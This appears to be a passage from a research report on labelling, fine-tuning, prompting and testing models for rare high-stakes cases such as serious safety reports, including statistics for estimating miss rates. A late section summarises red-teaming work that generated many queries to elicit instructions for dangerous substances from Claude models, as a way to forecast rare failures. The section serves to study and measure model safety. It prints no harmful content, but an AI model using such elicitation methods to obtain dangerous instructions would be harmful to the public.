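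They then selected for coverage alone, by dividing the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and taking one example from each. This did about as well as random selection on the three question sets, but on a much more varied collection of training data, it beat every other method when the subset was small.

A subset that mirrors the full set still has only one serious report in 1,000, so this kind of coverage doesn't solve the problem of rare types. Taking one example per cluster might help if unusual reports form clusters of their own. Pandia and colleagues measured only average accuracy, so their results don't show whether that happens.

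Most of these methods also save computing time rather than experts' time, because they choose among examples that already have answers. *APT* (Rao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) likewise needed an answer to every question, to find the ones that older 7-billion-parameter models got wrong. After training on those questions and similar ones, the models scored up to six points higher in maths, programming and following instructions. In preference training, where a model learns from pairs of answers and a verdict on which is better, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from active selection, and selection rules didn't help Ye and Benton's reward models either.

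Active selection helps more when some classes are scarce. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, compared selection methods on several unbalanced collections, giving each class equal weight in the score. With a tenth of one set of questions labelled, accuracy was 83% with random selection and 94% with the best active method. On a set of news items, the figures were 66% and 76%.

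Zhang and colleagues' own method combines the guesses of a general model with those of the model in training. When the two together are confident, it accepts the general model's label without asking anyone. They report that it needed less than half as many labels as the best existing method. The gains on text are much less clear. With 10% of the cases labelled, at least one ordinary active learning method beat theirs in each of the five main text comparisons. The general model's guesses on those collections were only 7% to 54% accurate, so they were of little help.

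### Cases the model gets confidently wrong

Suppose one form of serious report reads almost exactly like an ordinary complaint, and the first model marks every such report as routine with 99% confidence. The most similar reports are ordinary complaints, which it also marks as routine. Google's method selects neighbouring reports that the model has labelled differently, so it never sends these reports to an expert. A method that picks the reports on which the model is least confident would miss them too. Without expert labels for this form, the next model is likely to make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues' approach could make the problem worse by adding these reports to the training set as confirmed routine cases.

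Researchers call such errors unknown unknowns. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of an image classifier that confidently labels a white dog as a cat, and explains that active learning can't find these errors because it relies on the model's uncertainty.

Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, measured how serious the problem is. They trained a small language model to find hate speech directed at religious groups, which made up 1.3% of a collection of social media comments. The model started with 100 labelled comments, including 50 hateful ones that all targeted Muslims. They then used each selection method to choose 1,000 more comments to label, and measured how much of the hate speech against the seven omitted groups the final model found, averaged over 25 runs.

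| How the comments were chosen | Found, group in the starting set | Found, omitted groups | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 49% | 17% | 0.13 |
| Least confident predictions | 10% | 2% | 0.06 |
| Uncertain but varied (BADGE) | 22% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Least like the labelled comments | 53% | 55% | 0.16 |

Choosing the comments the model was least confident about did worse than choosing at random. Discriminative active learning worked best for the omitted groups. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones and picks the comments that classifier rates most likely to be unlabelled, without using the first model's predictions. Of the 101 hateful comments this method picked, 94 targeted omitted groups.

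Most of this was not visible in the F1 scores. A team comparing the last two methods in the table by F1 would have had little reason to prefer either, because neither score differed significantly from the best. But one method found 10% of the hate speech against omitted groups and the other found 55%.

Active selection doesn't always leave this blind spot. In a second experiment, the starting set covered world news but left out sport, the other half of the target class. Every active method found 86–91% of the sports articles, compared with 56% for random selection. Sports articles are probably easy to recognise once the model has seen a few. On hate speech, the model trained with least-confidence selection found only 10% of the comments about the group it had started with, so its failure there was partly a general one.

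Silcock and Löwe used one small model, and their test set had only 63 comments about the omitted groups. A larger model might recognise those comments from pretraining, but it would have less of an advantage with a danger specific to one organisation. Even the best methods had a precision below 0.2 on hate speech, so more than four in five of the comments they flagged were false alarms.

### Audits and searches

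A random audit can find confident mistakes because every report has the same chance of selection, whatever the model predicts. But it is slow because misses are rare. If the model misses half of the serious reports, about one in 2,000 of the reports it passes as routine is serious. Experts who audit 1,000 of these have a 39% chance of finding at least one miss, and they would need to audit about 6,000 for a 95% chance.

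A compromise is to select cases at random but give uncertain ones a higher chance of being chosen. *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning* (2019) found that this worked almost as well as always taking the most uncertain cases, and that it could help when the starting set was badly chosen. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* proposes a search that alternates between areas where it has already found confident mistakes and areas nobody has checked. That would suit the disguised serious reports if they resemble one another, because finding one by luck would lead to the rest.

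When experts know what to look for, searching finds serious reports much faster than labelling reports at random. Suppose a search for certain product names and symptoms returns 1,000 of the year's 100,000 reports, including 60 of the 100 serious ones. Experts would then need to label about 170 reports to find ten serious ones, instead of 10,000. But the other 40 serious reports use different words, and a model trained on the search results may learn to miss them. It can be hard to foresee what a search will leave out. Silcock and Löwe describe a search for news about contraception in which "birth control" seemed a precise phrase but brought up mostly Catholic perspectives.

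Similarity search starts from an example instead of a word. Software converts each report into a list of numbers that represents its content, then finds the reports whose numbers are closest to those of a known serious one. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) found that pretrained models' representations placed examples of the same concept close together for many rare concepts the models had not learned to label. Its method considers only the neighbours of labelled examples, so it can search billions of items. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (2024) describes an earlier Google system that chose images for review if they were similar to known violations or came from accounts that had broken the rules before. The second criterion doesn't depend on what the image looks like. An organisation could likewise review reports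 about products or sites with past incidents, even if the reports' wording seems routine.

### Cases that experts write

Experts can write examples of rare cases they remember or fear. At $95 an hour, a case would cost about $32 if it takes 20 minutes to write. Finding one serious report by labelling in order of arrival costs about $7,900, which would pay for roughly 250 written cases. Experts can also write near misses, such as a harmless report that mentions the same symptom as a serious one, so that the model doesn't learn to escalate reports because of a single word.

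There is little direct evidence on how well such cases work for fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from studies that ask people to fool a model. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) describes how Attenberg and colleagues made a game of finding a model's confident mistakes, and found that the mistakes followed patterns. This suggests that finding a few mistakes can reveal a whole type of failure. The paper's own method generates more examples around known blind spots, and retraining on them reduced the number of highly confident errors.

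Experts who write cases from memory are likely to include the signs that made a case memorable and leave out the irrelevant detail that fills a real report. Having them alter a real routine report instead would keep much of that detail. Neither method will cover a danger that the experts have never met or imagined.

### Cases that models write

Language models can write thousands of new examples from a few real ones. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, tested this on rare categories. They trained models to assign patents to 64 categories of assistive technology, starting from 165 real patents. Fifty-eight of the categories had only two or three examples each. Language models then wrote 22,000 to 28,000 new texts for the categories.

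With the synthetic texts, the main classifier's F1 rose from 0.12 to 0.70, and the rarest categories gained about 0.40 on average. But copying the 165 real patents until the training set was equally large raised F1 to 0.68. Copies contain no new information, so the original model had probably not trained for long enough. When every category had equal weight, F1 was 0.475 with synthetic texts and 0.423 with copies, so the benefit of synthetic texts for rare categories was closer to 0.05 than to 0.40. A second classifier gained much more from synthetic texts than from copies, although a numerical problem in the training software affected some of its results.

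The best mixture was about 20–30% real text. The few real examples were essential, since the main classifier's F1 fell to 0.29 when it trained only on synthetic texts. Synthetic texts also helped the rare categories when real data were plentiful. Adding them to a training set with all 9,566 real patents raised overall F1 only from 0.876 to 0.883, but it raised the average F1 across categories from 0.646 to 0.702.

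Language models may not be necessary for creating artificial text examples. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) compared examples written by language models with the much simpler technique of interpolating between the numerical representations of real examples. The written examples were never significantly better, and they fell further behind as the class sizes became more unequal. Synthetic images have produced clearer gains. Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks*, improved the detection of rare chest conditions and surface cracks using synthetic images generated from only 20 to 50 real ones, with diminishing returns as they added more synthetic images. Jiang, Subedar and Tickoo (2026), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification*, report an improvement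 of more than 28% on the rarest kind of skin lesion.

A team can also use active learning to choose the examples on which a stronger model bases new ones. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a stronger model write new maths and logic problems based on those the model in training was least certain about. This produced better results than generating the same number of problems in one batch beforehand. The new problems tended to be as hard as the ones they were based on. Like other methods that select by uncertainty, this one would miss cases where the model is certain but wrong.

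When a language model generates training cases for expert judgement, the labels are the least reliable part. The model can generate a hundred reports of a rare side effect, but if its labels for which ones the organisation would escalate are guesses, fine-tuning will treat those guesses as expert judgements. Experts should at least check a sample of the generated cases for each rare type.

### Correcting for an unnatural mix

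Searching for serious reports, writing new ones and copying existing ones all make them more common in the training set than in real life. A model trained on such a set will overestimate the chance that a report is serious.

If the team has changed only the proportions of the two classes, the correction is simple. A model's odds that a report is serious combine the evidence in the report with how common serious reports were in training. Changing the mix multiplies the odds by a constant, so dividing by that constant undoes the change. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) calls it the oversampling ratio:

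o = [s / (1 − s)] / [p / (1 − p)]

corrected odds = model's odds / o

Here s is the share of serious reports in the training set, and p is their prevalence among incoming reports. If s is 0.4 and p is 0.001, o is 666. A predicted probability of 90% means odds of 9. Dividing by o gives corrected odds of 0.0135, or a probability of about 1.3%.

With the costs in the screening example, escalating a report is worthwhile when its true chance is above one in 501, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 57% on the uncorrected scale. A team that forgot the correction and escalated every report with a predicted probability above 0.2% would send experts reports with a true chance as low as one in 333,000.

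Rebalancing the classes in a training set often isn't worth the trouble if it adds no new cases. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained medical risk models on ten data sets covering about 606,000 patients, after making the two classes equal in size by copying, deleting or interpolating cases. None of the three methods made the models systematically better at ranking patients by risk, and all made the predicted risks less accurate. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the interpolation method, concludes that moving the threshold for a positive verdict changes the verdicts in the same way and leaves the probabilities intact. None of the 71 experimental studies it examined checked whether the probabilities were accurate.

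These models mostly used tables of measurements, so the size of the effect could differ for language models. Copying may still help a language model that has not trained for long enough.

The formula fails if the selection also changes what the cases in each class look like. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, applied an equivalent formula to models trained on interpolated cases, and the average error in their probabilities rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Adjusting the probabilities to match outcomes on separate real cases reduced the error to 0.026. One popular version of this adjustment fits an S-shaped curve, but Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, show that it may be unsuitable after a team has deleted cases from the larger class.

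Google's method is more likely to select ads near the boundary between the classes, so it changes which cases are in the sample as well as the proportions. *Sampling Bias Correction for Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) shows that correcting for this kind of selection requires a separate ratio for each case, based on how likely the case was to enter the sample under either label. Nobody can calculate this ratio for a report that had no chance of selection.

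A team can avoid the problem by drawing a separate sample in which every report has a known chance of selection. Experts might label all the reports that the model scores highest, one in ten of the middle group and one in 100 of the rest. When the team adjusts the probabilities, each report from the last group counts 100 times. The estimates will still be rough for rare types, because a single serious report in that group would stand for about 100 that the experts never saw.

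## Prompts, retrieval and newer general models in place of more labels

An organisation can give a general model its experts' knowledge without further training, by supplying written rules, solved cases or documents found by a search tool with each report. This could save a lot of labelling for rare cases. Finding ten examples of a type that makes up one in 1,000 reports costs about $79,000 in expert labels. If an expert can describe the type in 20 minutes, the description costs about $32, and the model can apply it to the first such report that arrives.

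### The case for leaving the weights alone

A prompt has room for many such descriptions. If an organisation has 200 rare types and writes a 100-word rule for each, the rules take up about 27,000 tokens. *You probably don't want to fine-tune* (Couch, 2026) lists the price of Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-priced general model, as $2 per million input tokens. Including all 200 rules would therefore add about five cents to the cost of each report, or half a cent if the provider can reuse a stored copy of the text.

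Couch argues that fine-tuning is usually the wrong choice even for ordinary tasks. A team has to choose a base model, obtain suitable data, find training settings that work and design a way to score the results. Couch expects the first version to take specialists several weeks. If a better general model comes out, the team has to repeat much of that work to benefit from it, whereas it could have tried an existing prompt on the new model the same day. Models are improving quickly enough for this to matter. Couch reports that in late 2025 no model with fewer than 35 billion parameters could complete a simple programming task even once in ten attempts, but by September 2026 an 8-billion-parameter model completed it eight times out of ten.

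Couch also distrusts evaluations in which a small fine-tuned model outscores the leading general ones. In Couch's experience, raising a small model's score on one test is fairly easy, but preserving its general abilities is much harder. A model that sorts insurance claims, for example, should still detect when two accounts of an accident contradict each other. This objection matters most for rare cases. An unusual case may require an ability that none of the routine training cases needed, and a test of routine cases wouldn't show that the model had lost it.

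In *When to Fine-Tune*, the AI educator Andrew Ng is more favourable to fine-tuning, but he estimates that perhaps three-quarters of the teams using it could get good results with simpler methods. He knows of no better way for the other quarter. These shares are his impression from the companies he sees, not survey results.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to organisations that had never used it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products the company is retiring, organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to start training jobs on 2 July, and the remaining customers will lose it on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Two years earlier, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024)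 had promised further investment in customisation and said that a few dozen examples could already produce strong results.

OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning. In an email to developers, it said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so fewer uses require fine-tuning (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*).

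Some developers doubt that this is the whole explanation, though none of those quoted here has evidence of OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on the company's forum, one developer notes that customers could use supervised fine-tuning only on GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement learning only on o4-mini. Demand may have fallen partly because OpenAI never opened its newer models to fine-tuning. Another developer suspects a shortage of computing capacity, and a user in a second thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wonders whether the company wants to save money.

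Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, had already extended GPT-4o fine-tuning for its existing customers. It reported that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. This heavy use by a small number of organisations fits the view of Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes monitoring tools for AI. Voss, whom Sawers quotes, thinks that a few companies with their own machine learning teams are training models more than ever, while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Sawers's article appeared on the website of Tessl, which sells such tools, but it also notes that Google and Amazon still offer managed fine-tuning.

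OpenAI's decision is reasonable evidence that most developers can do without fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence about tasks that need expert judgement. A few dozen examples could often teach a model to follow instructions and produce the right format, so it makes sense that better models no longer need them. The email's explanation doesn't cover standards that nobody has written down.

A model fine-tuned on a provider's platform lasts only as long as the provider supports it. OpenAI, for example, set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of o4-mini. An organisation that has kept its expert labels and the full reports can reuse them with another model.

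### Rules that an expert can state

A written rule can cover a type with no examples, provided an expert thinks of the type in advance and can say how to recognise it. Even an imprecise rule can be useful. Suppose a rule catches 80 of the year's 100 serious reports but also escalates 2% of the routine ones. Using the loss values from the screening example, the total loss falls from 50,000 units to about 12,000.

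Written rules work less well for categories that an organisation has invented. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) cites earlier research in which prompted models rivalled trained ones on established categories but did worse on categories that a study had defined for itself. This is probably because established categories appear many times in a general model's training data, which lets the model fill the gaps in a short definition, while for a new category it has only the definition.

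That study needed a new distinction between general legal information and legal advice. In a pilot with 150 chatbot responses, neither revised written guidance nor example phrases from experts improved agreement. To classify responses, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on a small hand-labelled set. Its average F1 was 0.77, which they call moderate, on 91 responses that two annotators had labelled the same way. The model could process only the first 512 tokens of a response, which cut off the end of 54% of them, and its input did not include the client's question or the rubric for the case. All of this would have fit in a large general model's prompt. The study therefore found limits to both approaches but did not show which is better.

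### Solved cases in the prompt

Solved cases in a prompt can convey a judgement that the expert can't put into words, much as training labels do, but they can also make a model less accurate. *Validate Your Authority* (2026) tested models on classifying how court decisions treat earlier decisions. On the more detailed set of categories, GPT-5-mini was right 67.7% of the time without examples and 57.6% with them.

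*LAMUS* (2026), a study of how sentences function in US legal arguments, found the same pattern. The accuracy of one legal model, law-LLM, fell from 60% to around 30% when the prompt included examples, and fine-tuning for the task was the most accurate method. The models were fairly small, and stronger ones may make better use of examples. A handful of examples can also skew a model's estimate of how common each category is, or lead it to rely on details that those examples happen to share.

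For a rare type of report, the prompt has to include the right examples. An organisation with ten serious reports on file could include all ten every time. With 200 rare types and ten 500-word examples of each, the examples would total a million words, so software would have to select those most similar to the incoming report. This selection fails on serious reports that read like ordinary complaints, the cases where the organisation most needs it. The most similar past reports will be ordinary complaints marked "routine", and including them will push the model further towards the wrong answer.

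Putting solved cases in the prompt lets the organisation avoid training a model, but its experts still have to find or write ten serious reports.

### Facts that a model can look up

Retrieval is the most convincing substitute for more labels when a case depends on a recorded fact. In Kandpal and colleagues' experiments, supplying the right paragraph removed the models' disadvantage on rare facts. *A Role-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for Financial Education Question Answering with LLMs* (2025) tested models on finance questions, giving them textbook passages and a critique of their draft answers. With this help, GPT-4o-mini, a small general model, reached 69.9%, compared with 65.2% for FinGPT, a model fine-tuned for finance, working alone. FinGPT reached 72.9% with the same help, so combining retrieval with fine-tuning worked better than either alone.

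It is often harder to tell what to look up for a real case than for a textbook question. The patients in the rare-disease test by Eiz AlDin and colleagues had an average of about 128 recorded signs and symptoms, which form 8,128 possible pairs. A system that searched for every pair would turn up many associations that are true but irrelevant. Retrieval becomes useful for checking a suspicion once a person or model has formed one. A specialist, for example, may notice at once that two of the signs belong together.

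Retrieval also can't supply a standard that the organisation never wrote down. If experts escalate a certain kind of report out of habit, no document will explain it. A search tool can retrieve their past decisions, which are the nearest thing to a record, but that again requires labelled cases.

### Specialist models tested against general ones

Differences in the specialist models' training data explain why comparisons of specialist and general models seem to contradict one another. Many specialist models are trained on material about a whole field, such as exam questions, rather than on examples of the task being tested.

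Training on a whole field has had mixed results in medicine. *Medmarks* (2026) compared six recent medical models with general ones and found that the medical training helped on most of its health data sets. In *MEDSYN* (2026), medical models diagnosed 64.1% of complex heart and lung cases correctly, compared with 60.0% for commercial general models and 46.2% for open general models with ten times as many parameters. But this result stood out among eight specialties, so chance may account for some of the lead. In *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests critical reading of medical papers, the only significant difference between a medical model and its general counterpart favoured the general model. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B was worse than the general version at interpreting medical jargon and more overconfident about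 it.

A newer general model can easily make up for the lack of specialist training. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on finding errors in financial documents. DianJin-R1-7B, a finance model, had an F1 of 15.8%, better than the general model it came from, but Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of about the same size, reached 40.0%. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) reviews earlier work on finance and concludes that specialist training produces large gains on simple classification, such as whether a news item is positive, but leaves small models behind leading general models on complex reasoning.

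Fine-tuning does better when the model trains on the task itself, as in LAMUS, Bridgewater's screening tasks and the court decisions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used, where the fine-tuned model beat the best general model by nine points. An organisation with its own labelled reports could train a model this way. The poor results of ready-made specialist models are therefore little reason for it to avoid fine-tuning, though they suggest it would gain little from buying one. The next general model could still match or overtake the fine-tuned model, but the organisation could then fine-tune a newer model on the same labels.

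Models can also be specialised with unlabelled text. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, continued the pretraining of 7-billion-parameter models on German medical text. This raised one model family's win rate in head-to-head comparisons with a general 24-billion-parameter model about 3.5-fold, although the specialised models sometimes mixed languages and wrote at greater length. An organisation could train a model on its archive in the same way, without any expert labels. This would teach the model the vocabulary and usual content of reports, but not which reports the experts would escalate.

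### What each option costs to run

A small fine-tuned model is usually much cheaper to run than a leading general one, and Bridgewater's cost about a fourteenth as much. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that it averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on one set of benchmarks. Fable 5.2's price is already too high to justify for many tasks, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

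Screening a report is a much smaller job than those benchmark tasks. Suppose that for each report, Sonnet 5 reads 2,000 tokens at $2 per million and writes 100 at $10 per million, while Fable 5.2 reads 10,000 tokens of rules and documents and writes 5,000, mostly reasoning. A fine-tuned open-weight model generally needs its own processor, which Couch prices at about $44,000 a year.

| | 100,000 reports a year | 100 million reports a year |
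|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | $500 | $500,000 |
| Fable 5.2 | $28,000 | $28 million |
| Fine-tuned model on one rented processor | $44,000 | $44,000 |

The last row assumes that one processor can keep up, and it leaves out the cost of labels. On these figures, the fine-tuned model becomes cheaper than Sonnet 5 at about 8.8 million reports a year. An organisation with 100,000 reports could rent the processor for a few hours at a time if the reports can wait, but it would save less than $500 a year, too little to ever cover the cost of labelling.

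At Google's scale, the running cost alone can justify fine-tuning. Judging 100 billion ads at half a cent each would cost $500 million. For smaller organisations, the saving from fine-tuning matters mainly if only the most expensive general model is good enough. That saving will probably shrink, since Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

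### Judgement that experts can only show

The better argument for labels is that experts can't state everything they know. In both the Bridgewater study and Ye and Benton's experiments, fine-tuning worked better than rewriting prompts. Ng also recommends fine-tuning for tasks that even people need many examples to learn, such as deciding when a frustrated customer should get a refund and when a manager should step in.

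In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested how well six general models could do its own staff's work from instructions, background material and examples. The 11 tasks covered areas such as graphic design and planning research. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt per task, without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

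Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own work against an unwritten standard may not help much.

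In the October round, models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, and worse when they had to learn a pattern from examples. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many samples of its graphic style, but the model made a cluttered chart where a staff designer made a simple one. An employee would normally learn such a style by seeing finished work and having drafts corrected.

Epoch didn't test any fine-tuned models, so its results can't show that training on expert labels would have closed the gap. Producing a research plan is also much harder than giving a verdict on a report, and general models may already be good enough at giving verdicts. General models are also improving quickly. Epoch dropped a basic chart task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

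### Dividing up one caseload

A single caseload will often involve rules that experts can write down, facts that a model can look up, and judgements that experts can only show through examples. Suppose written rules would catch 50 of the year's 100 serious reports and retrieval another 30, but only an experienced specialist would recognise the last 20. For the first 80, experts would use their time better by writing the rules and choosing the documents than by labelling thousands of examples.

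Only the last 20 need labels, and they are the hardest to find. They make up one in 5,000 reports, so finding ten of them by labelling reports in order of arrival would take about 50,000 labels, five times as many as finding ten serious reports of any kind.

Rules and retrieval can make that search easier. If they reliably settle 90,000 of the year's reports, experts need to search only the other 10,000, where one report in 500 is difficult and serious. Finding ten examples would then take about 5,000 labels. But rules don't catch these difficult reports, so the first model may wrongly settle some of them as routine. If it does this with half of them, experts would have to label all 10,000 remaining reports to find the ten that are left, and the other ten would be missing from the fine-tuned model's training data.

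## Testing a model on rare cases and passing cases to people

Showing that a model handles a rare type of case reliably can take far more labels than training it. Finding ten serious reports for training takes about 10,000 labels, while showing that the model misses fewer than 1% of serious reports takes about 300,000.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model misses a share e of serious reports. The chance that it gets n of them right in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. A test with no misses rules out a miss rate of e, with 95% confidence, if that chance is 5% or less. At the limit:

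(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so e ≈ 3/n. If a model makes no errors on n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Serious reports tested, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate | Random reports needed to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
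| 100 | 3% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 million |

A test on 300,000 random reports would use up three years' intake and cost about $2.4 million at $8 a label. Testing overall accuracy takes far fewer reports. If the model makes no errors on 300 random reports, its overall error rate is probably below 1%, but there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 was serious.

A good model can also fail the test. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, the chance of no misses in 300 serious reports is only 22%. After one miss, the test needs about 470 serious reports in total to show a rate below 1%, and after two it needs about 630. The rule assumes that the cases are independent. If 300 serious reports all concern the same faulty product, they are closer to one case than to 300.

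Medical researchers face the same problem. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied systems that diagnose rare diseases and endorse only the diagnoses they are most confident about. Certifying that a system is right 80% of the time on the tenth of patients it is most confident about would take about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases, but the collection they used, drawn from published case reports, has 4,780.

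Checking only a few of the cases that a model passes as normal can leave most of its misses undiscovered. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* tested a product that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Of the 5,042 scans in the test, 81 showed clots. The evaluators reviewed only 2.2% of the scans that the software had marked negative, or roughly 110. Even if a check of that size found no misses, under the rule of three there could still be misses in up to 2.7% of the negative scans, or more than 130 patients, compared with the 81 known cases.

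### Sampling suspicious cases more heavily

A test needs fewer labels if experts look where errors are likely and then correct for having done so. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide the cases into groups, such as by predicted class, and favour suspicious cases within each group. Their estimate is:

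error rate ≈ Σ wⱼ × average of (z × p / q) over the labelled cases in group j

Here wⱼ is group j's share of all cases, and z is 1 if the model got a case wrong and 0 if not. The chance of drawing that case at random from its group is p, and the chance under the actual sampling plan is q. A case that is ten times as likely to be drawn under the plan as at random therefore counts for a tenth as much.

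On a company data set of 342,035 cases, where the model was wrong on 0.44%, 500 labels chosen this way gave as precise an estimate as about 3,200 random labels would have. The gain depends on how well the suspicion score predicts errors. On a small breast cancer data set, favouring suspicious cases without grouping them first was slightly worse than random sampling.

Other researchers have tested reweighted sampling on text. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compared it with random sampling for estimating recall, the share of relevant passages that a classifier finds. Over 1,000 repetitions, the estimates from both methods averaged close to the true recall of 0.95, but their spread was 0.014 with reweighted sampling and 0.034 with random sampling.

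These gains may not carry over to serious reports that a model classifies as routine with high confidence. Suppose the model escalates 1,000 of the year's reports, including 80 of the 100 serious ones, so its true miss rate is 20%. Experts label all 1,000 and a random sample of 1,000 from the other 99,000, with each report in the random sample counted 99 times. That sample has an 82% chance of containing none of the 20 missed reports, which would make the estimated miss rate zero. If it contains one, the estimate is 55%. A method that is sound over many repetitions can therefore give a badly wrong estimate in the one test the organisation runs.

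Checking reports about products with past incidents would help find missed reports. If 15 of the 20 missed reports concern such products, and the model passed 2,000 reports about them, labelling half of those 2,000 would uncover seven or eight misses.

When the labels already exist, a team can build a smaller test set by keeping every rare case and only some of the common ones. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) does this for money laundering, with two legitimate transactions for each illicit one. Recall is the same as on the full set, and reweighting brings precision, the share of flagged transactions that are illicit, close to its full-set value. The smaller set makes expensive language models cheaper to test but doesn't reduce the labelling needed.

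### A test set for each case type

An organisation can also search its archives for serious reports, or have experts write them, and test the model on those alone. At about $32 each, 300 written reports would cost $9,600 instead of $2.4 million. The organisation could measure false alarms on a separate set of routine reports, then combine the two results using the known prevalence of each type.

Testing a model on rare cases works only if the collected reports resemble the ones it will receive. If the same experts wrote the training and test reports, both sets will leave out the same dangers, and the model may pass easily. Reports caught by others, such as customers, inspectors or courts, are better test material because neither the model nor the experts selected them.

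Each type of serious report also needs its own 300 test cases, with no misses, to rule out a miss rate above 1%. If there are ten types and the model misses none in a test with 30 cases of each, the test rules out an overall miss rate above 1%, but for any single type it rules out only rates above about 9.5%.

### Forecasting from near-failures

A test can record how close the model came to failing as well as whether it failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. For each query, they measure the probability that the model produces a particular unwanted output, which is often tiny but seldom zero. They convert each probability p to a score:

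ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores in a large sample follow a simple pattern:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one query in n exceeds. The team fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to larger n. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 1% chance of causing a failure and the worst in 1,000 has a 5% chance. The line then predicts about 14% for the worst in 10,000 and 28% for the worst in 100,000.

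To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, all meant to get a model to explain how to make the substance. For four Claude models, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Some forecasts were far off, and the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50.

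Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for key terms. The forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases. Sampling whole answers takes a lot of computation, which later work aims to reduce. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from an altered model that produces harmful outputs more often, then corrects for the alteration. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model but focus more of the sampling on unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

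An organisation could apply the same idea to the probability its model gives to "routine" on serious reports. It would still need at least 100 serious reports to start with, so the method can extend a rare-case test but not replace it. Jones and colleagues also assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, which would no longer hold if a new form of serious report appeared.

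### Handling only the confident cases

A model that isn't reliable enough to judge every report may still be reliable on some of them. Deferral means passing a case to a person instead of letting the model decide it. The usual method is to set a confidence threshold and defer every case where the model's confidence isn't above it.

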